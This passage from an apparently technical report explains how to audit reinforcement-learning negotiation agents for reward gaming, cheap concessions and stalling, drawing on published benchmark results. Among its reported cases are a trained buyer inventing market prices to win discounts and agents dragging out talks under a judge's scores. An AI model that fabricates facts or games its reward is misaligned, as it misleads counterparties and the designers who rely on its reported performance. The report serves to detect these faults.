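Any of the first four counts as gaming only if the return also rises. If return and utility both fall, the cause is something else, such as poor value estimates or too little data. A single checkpoint can also mislead, since Liu and colleagues' buyer went through deadlock and the multi-buyer seller went through cheap deals before either became good. The designer should choose which checkpoint to keep by its utility on the validation scenarios. Hua and colleagues did this when they trained one model on several kinds of negotiation in turn, testing it every 20 steps and keeping the version with the highest average utility.

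### Concession curves

A concession curve shows the agent's average first offer, second offer and so on. Hua and colleagues published curves for a 4-billion-parameter buyer haggling over Craigslist items, on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the listing price. The next table converts their averages into dollars for one of their examples, an item with a listing price of $275 and a buyer's target of $209.

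| Buyer | 1st offer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Opens below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After imitating example negotiations | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

The untrained buyer's curve shows the pattern of a cheap concession, with three-quarters of its total concession coming right after its first offer. In the talks over this item, it opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

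The size of the concessions is misleading on its own. Between its first and fourth offers, the trained buyer moves about 1.5 times the gap, while the untrained one moves only 0.4 times. But most of the trained buyer's movement is below its target, where it costs nothing. An auditor should therefore look at where the offers are as well as how far they move. The later points also need caution, because the fourth average includes only talks that reach a fourth offer.

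A low opening followed by steady increases differs from hardening and returning, because the offers move in only one direction. Reversals can also occur without any reward for them. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), an off-the-shelf GPT-4o-mini acting as a buyer went from $480 to $475 and $450, then back up to $480 before agreeing. The paper calls this unstable anchoring and reports it especially in smaller models. A designer who finds reversals in a trained agent should count them in the untrained model too before blaming the reward.

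When the talks cover several items, one price curve is not enough to show whether the agent concedes too much. Hua and colleagues report that in the camping-supplies game CaSiNo, the agent conceded too much in 17.3% of games before training and 13.6% after reinforcement learning. The share of games in which it strongly protected its own value rose from 17.3% to 24.2%. A version trained only to imitate example negotiations conceded too much in 29.4% of games. Imitation had made the Craigslist buyer firmer, so the same kind of training can have opposite effects in two games.

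The meeting-scheduling task gives the clearest case of a deal rate that overstates how well the agent negotiates. Before training on the task, the agent scheduled a meeting in 92% of games, but 63% of games had zero utility. Only 8% of games ended without a meeting, so about 55% must have ended in a worthless one, which is about 60% of the meetings it scheduled. After training, the agent scheduled meetings in 74% of games, and by the same arithmetic only about 12% of those were worthless. The comparison is flawed, though, because the "before" agent had already been trained to haggle over prices and may have behaved differently from the original model.

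All these agents were rewarded only at the end of a negotiation. The figures show what an improving negotiator looks like, but not whether step rewards would have helped or harmed it.

### Counterparties the agent has not met

An agent can look firm or accommodating simply because of the counterpart it faces, so the designer has to test it against other counterparts. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 13 language models through the same 1,800 negotiations with a simulated counterpart. Because they know that counterpart's limit and its rule for responding, they can calculate what the best possible strategy would have earned. This calculation helps identify cheap concessions, since a concession is cheap only if the agent could have kept the value.

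Their main measures, besides the deal rate, are the following:

- the share of the surplus captured, both per deal and over all talks where a deal is possible
- how often the agent makes a deal when no price suits both sides
- how accurately it estimates the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance
- how often it breaks a rule, such as its own price limit.

They also ran simple scripts that give up a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

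| Negotiator | Talks agreed, where possible | Surplus per deal | Surplus, failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Script conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Script conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

Doubao has the highest deal rate of any model but captures much less than Claude. But the fastest-conceding script does better than the slowest one, even per deal, so quick concessions don't prove a fault, at least against this counterpart. The scripts are also a useful minimum standard, and GPT-4o-mini falls below all of them.

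Nearly every model avoided agreeing when no deal was possible. This doesn't rule out stalling, because an agent that repeats one offer until the rounds run out also makes no deal. Zhang and colleagues therefore count separately how often the agent recognizes that no deal is possible and rejects. Their rules forbid taking back a concession, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether an agent hardens its position and then returns to its earlier offer.

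Their simulator can also change the counterpart's language without affecting its prices. All 13 models captured less surplus, by between 0.009 and 0.063, when the wording reflected the counterpart's attitude than when it was muted. The effect was smaller in talks over real products with a public reference price. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording draws out extra concessions and that pressure makes the agents brittle. An auditor can run the same comparison on a trained agent, and a drop in value under friendly wording would reveal cheap concessions that no scripted list of offers could detect.

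The final price also depends on who opens and at what price. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, Oh and colleagues found an average camera price of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the buyer made the first offer. Another Gemini model did slightly worse when it went first. Testing an agent only with the same side opening at the same price could therefore be misleading.

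Long and colleagues tested their full debt-collection agent, which combines the emotion selector with a trained 7-billion-parameter writer, against four counterparties.

| Debtor | Deal rate | Utility | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, used in training | 90% | 72.2% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 68.9% | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model | 25% | 13.3% | 8.7 |

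The results against the two new large models suggest that the agent learned more than the weaknesses of its practice partner. Its talks with them were also much shorter, so the 15 rounds on the first line don't show a general habit of stalling.

The failures against the small model have a different cause. Talks with it lasted 8.7 rounds on average. If the 75% that failed had all run to the 30-turn limit, the average would have been at least 22.5, so most of them must have broken down early. The small model could reach agreements, because the same selector with an untrained writer closed 85% of its talks with that model and had a utility of 62.1%.

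Long and colleagues also paired their debt agents with one another, and only 5–15% of those talks ended in agreement. The untrained model reached agreement with itself only 5% of the time, so training can't be the main reason for the deadlocks. The untrained model and the one with the selector had identical results in every pairing, so it is doubtful that the selector was working in these runs. Pairing finished agents also differs from training both sides together, where each agent's policy keeps changing in response to the other's.

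Testing an agent on a new problem can also reveal that it reaches agreement by accepting poor terms. On the student-sleep problem, the agent trained for it had a utility of 52.6%. The agents trained on debt and on hospital scheduling still reached agreement every time, but their utilities were 9.8% and 5.0%. Long and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to push a number up may not learn to push it down when the problem changes. This could explain the hospital agent's result, but the debt agent was trained to push the number down, as the sleep problem also requires, and did almost as badly.

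### Reading the transcripts

Nobody can read every dialogue, so it makes sense to start with those with a high return but low utility, then read the longest ones that ended in a deal. Reading can reveal faults that don't appear in the prices, or appear there only later.

An agent weakens its position when it gives away private information, even if it hasn't moved its offer. Before training, the Craigslist buyer in Hua and colleagues' study mentioned its own target price in 52.7% of its messages. Imitation training reduced this to 1.0%. In a second price-haggling task, 62% of the buyer's opening messages revealed its limit or its budget, and reinforcement learning practically eliminated the habit.

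After the same imitation training, the Craigslist buyer cited market prices in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%. It had no information about market prices, so it made some of them up. The resulting discounts would count as progress on all the numerical checks.

Reading transcripts can also show whether the outcome was recorded correctly. In two of the debt transcripts that Long and colleagues print, the debtor never accepts the recorded figure. If this is common, the deal rate, the utility and the return could all be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the error. A designer can look for such errors by having a person mark the final price in a random sample of dialogues and checking it against the log.

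### Did EmoDistill's selector learn to surrender?

The published result that looks most like a learned cheap concession comes from EmoDistill's emotion selector, which was trained on the shaped return. The next table shows the deal rate, utility and average number of rounds when a large model wrote the messages. In the middle column, the large model received a random emotion at each turn.

| Problem | No selector | Random emotions | Trained selector |
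|---|---|---|---|
| Debt recovery | 50%, 5.0%, 8.5 | 85%, 40.6%, 13.9 | 95%, 63.6%, 10.4 |
| Disaster rescue | 100%, 15.0%, 6.5 | 100%, 10.0%, 4.5 | 100%, 5.0%, 4.3 |
| Hospital scheduling | 100%, 35.0%, 4.5 | 100%, 30.0%, 4.2 | 100%, 0.0%, 3.1 |
| Student sleep | 100%, 45.9%, 2.5 | 100%, 43.8%, 2.5 | 100%, 47.9%, 2.8 |

The debt recovery results show no sign of cheap concessions. The deal rate nearly doubled, and the value per deal rose from 10.0% to 66.9% of the gap. The selector accounts for only part of the 59-point gain in utility, because random emotions account for about 36 of those points.

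The hospital result fits the pattern for cheap concession exactly. Twenty scenarios produce an average of 35.0% with a standard deviation of 47.7 when seven are worth the full gap and the other 13 are worth nothing. So the hospital apparently either got its whole target or gave in completely, and with the selector it gave in all 20 times.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the selector made no difference, the probability that all seven scenarios would change in the same direction, up or down, is 1 in 64. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the hospital result stands out among several comparisons. There is also only one trained selector for this problem, and another training run might have turned out differently.

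It is much less clear that the reward caused the surrender, because under the formula giving in also lowered the return, from 1.7 to 1.0 before discounting. Discounting favours quick deals, but these talks were too short for that to matter. At a factor of 0.95 per round, the return is still lower with the surrender, at about 0.85 compared with 1.35. If the code used the share of the gap as its return, as some of the worked examples suggest, surrendering would have earned nothing.

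The training data also make the bonus an unlikely cause. The recorded dialogues used random emotions. Random emotions led to agreement in all 20 scenarios of the hospital test, so failed talks were probably rare in the recorded dialogues too. The bonus would then have been nearly the same for every dialogue, and the selector could have learned very little from it. Poor value estimates seem a more likely cause, because the emotions the selector would have chosen rarely matched the recorded ones in the debt data.

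The results also depend on which model writes the messages. When Long and colleagues combined the selector with their trained 7-billion-parameter writers, utility on the hospital problem was between 20% and 45%. The all-or-nothing results could also come partly from the mediator, if it tended to record one side's figure when the two sides had not really agreed.

A direct test would retrain the selector on the same dialogues with a bonus of 0.5, with no decay weight, and with utility alone, repeating each version several times. Long and colleagues varied neither the bonus nor the decay. The test would not cost much, because only the returns of the recorded dialogues would need recalculating. Long and colleagues put the cost of language-model calls for all four problems at about $45, including $3.50 for the final tests, and all their reported experiments needed about 42 hours of computing on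 consumer graphics cards.

### Long talks under a different reward

The clearest hints of stalling in the same paper come from agents trained on a language-model judge's scores instead of the shaped return. Long and colleagues removed the emotions from both training and testing to see how much the emotions contributed. The 7-billion-parameter model then had these results on debt recovery.

| Training without emotions | Deal rate | Value per deal | Utility | Rounds |
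|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 35.3% | 8.8% | 11.2 |
| Imitation | 90% | 61.1% | 55.0% | 13.7 |
| Judge's scores | 40% | 28.7% | 11.5% | 24.2 |
| Imitation, then judge's scores | 50% | 76.7% | 38.4% | 23.6 |

Failed talks that run to the limit raise the average length, but they can't fully explain it. Even if every failure in the last row lasted 30 rounds, the successful talks must have averaged at least 17. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 15 for the agent trained only on the judge's scores.

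The last two rows probably have different explanations. The agent trained first by imitation got excellent terms when it reached a deal, so it more likely held out too long than stalled. On disaster rescue, the same training produced agreement every time, in 4.2 rounds and with a utility of 64.2%, so this training doesn't lengthen talks in general.

The agent trained only on the judge's scores looks more like a staller. Its talks ran 5 to 13 rounds longer than the untrained model's on all four problems. Its utility rose by under three points on debt recovery, stayed about level on hospital scheduling, and fell by 23 and 13 points on the other two. The judge's instructions include a penalty for repetition but none for time itself.

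The full system's debt talks may also have been longer than necessary. When Long and colleagues reduced the weight that training gave to messages with below-average scores, the talks took 7.8 to 9.5 rounds instead of 15.0. Utility ranged from 69.3% to 82.5%, compared with 72.2% at full weight. These differences in utility could be due to chance, since each setting had 20 scenarios and the standard deviation was around 30 points. Still, the extra rounds brought no visible benefit.

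Telling stalling from stubborn but genuine bargaining would require counting idle turns. The test program for the emotion-free agents did not save the dialogues, so nobody can check whether the creditor whose offers oscillated for 30 rounds was trying new arguments or repeating itself.
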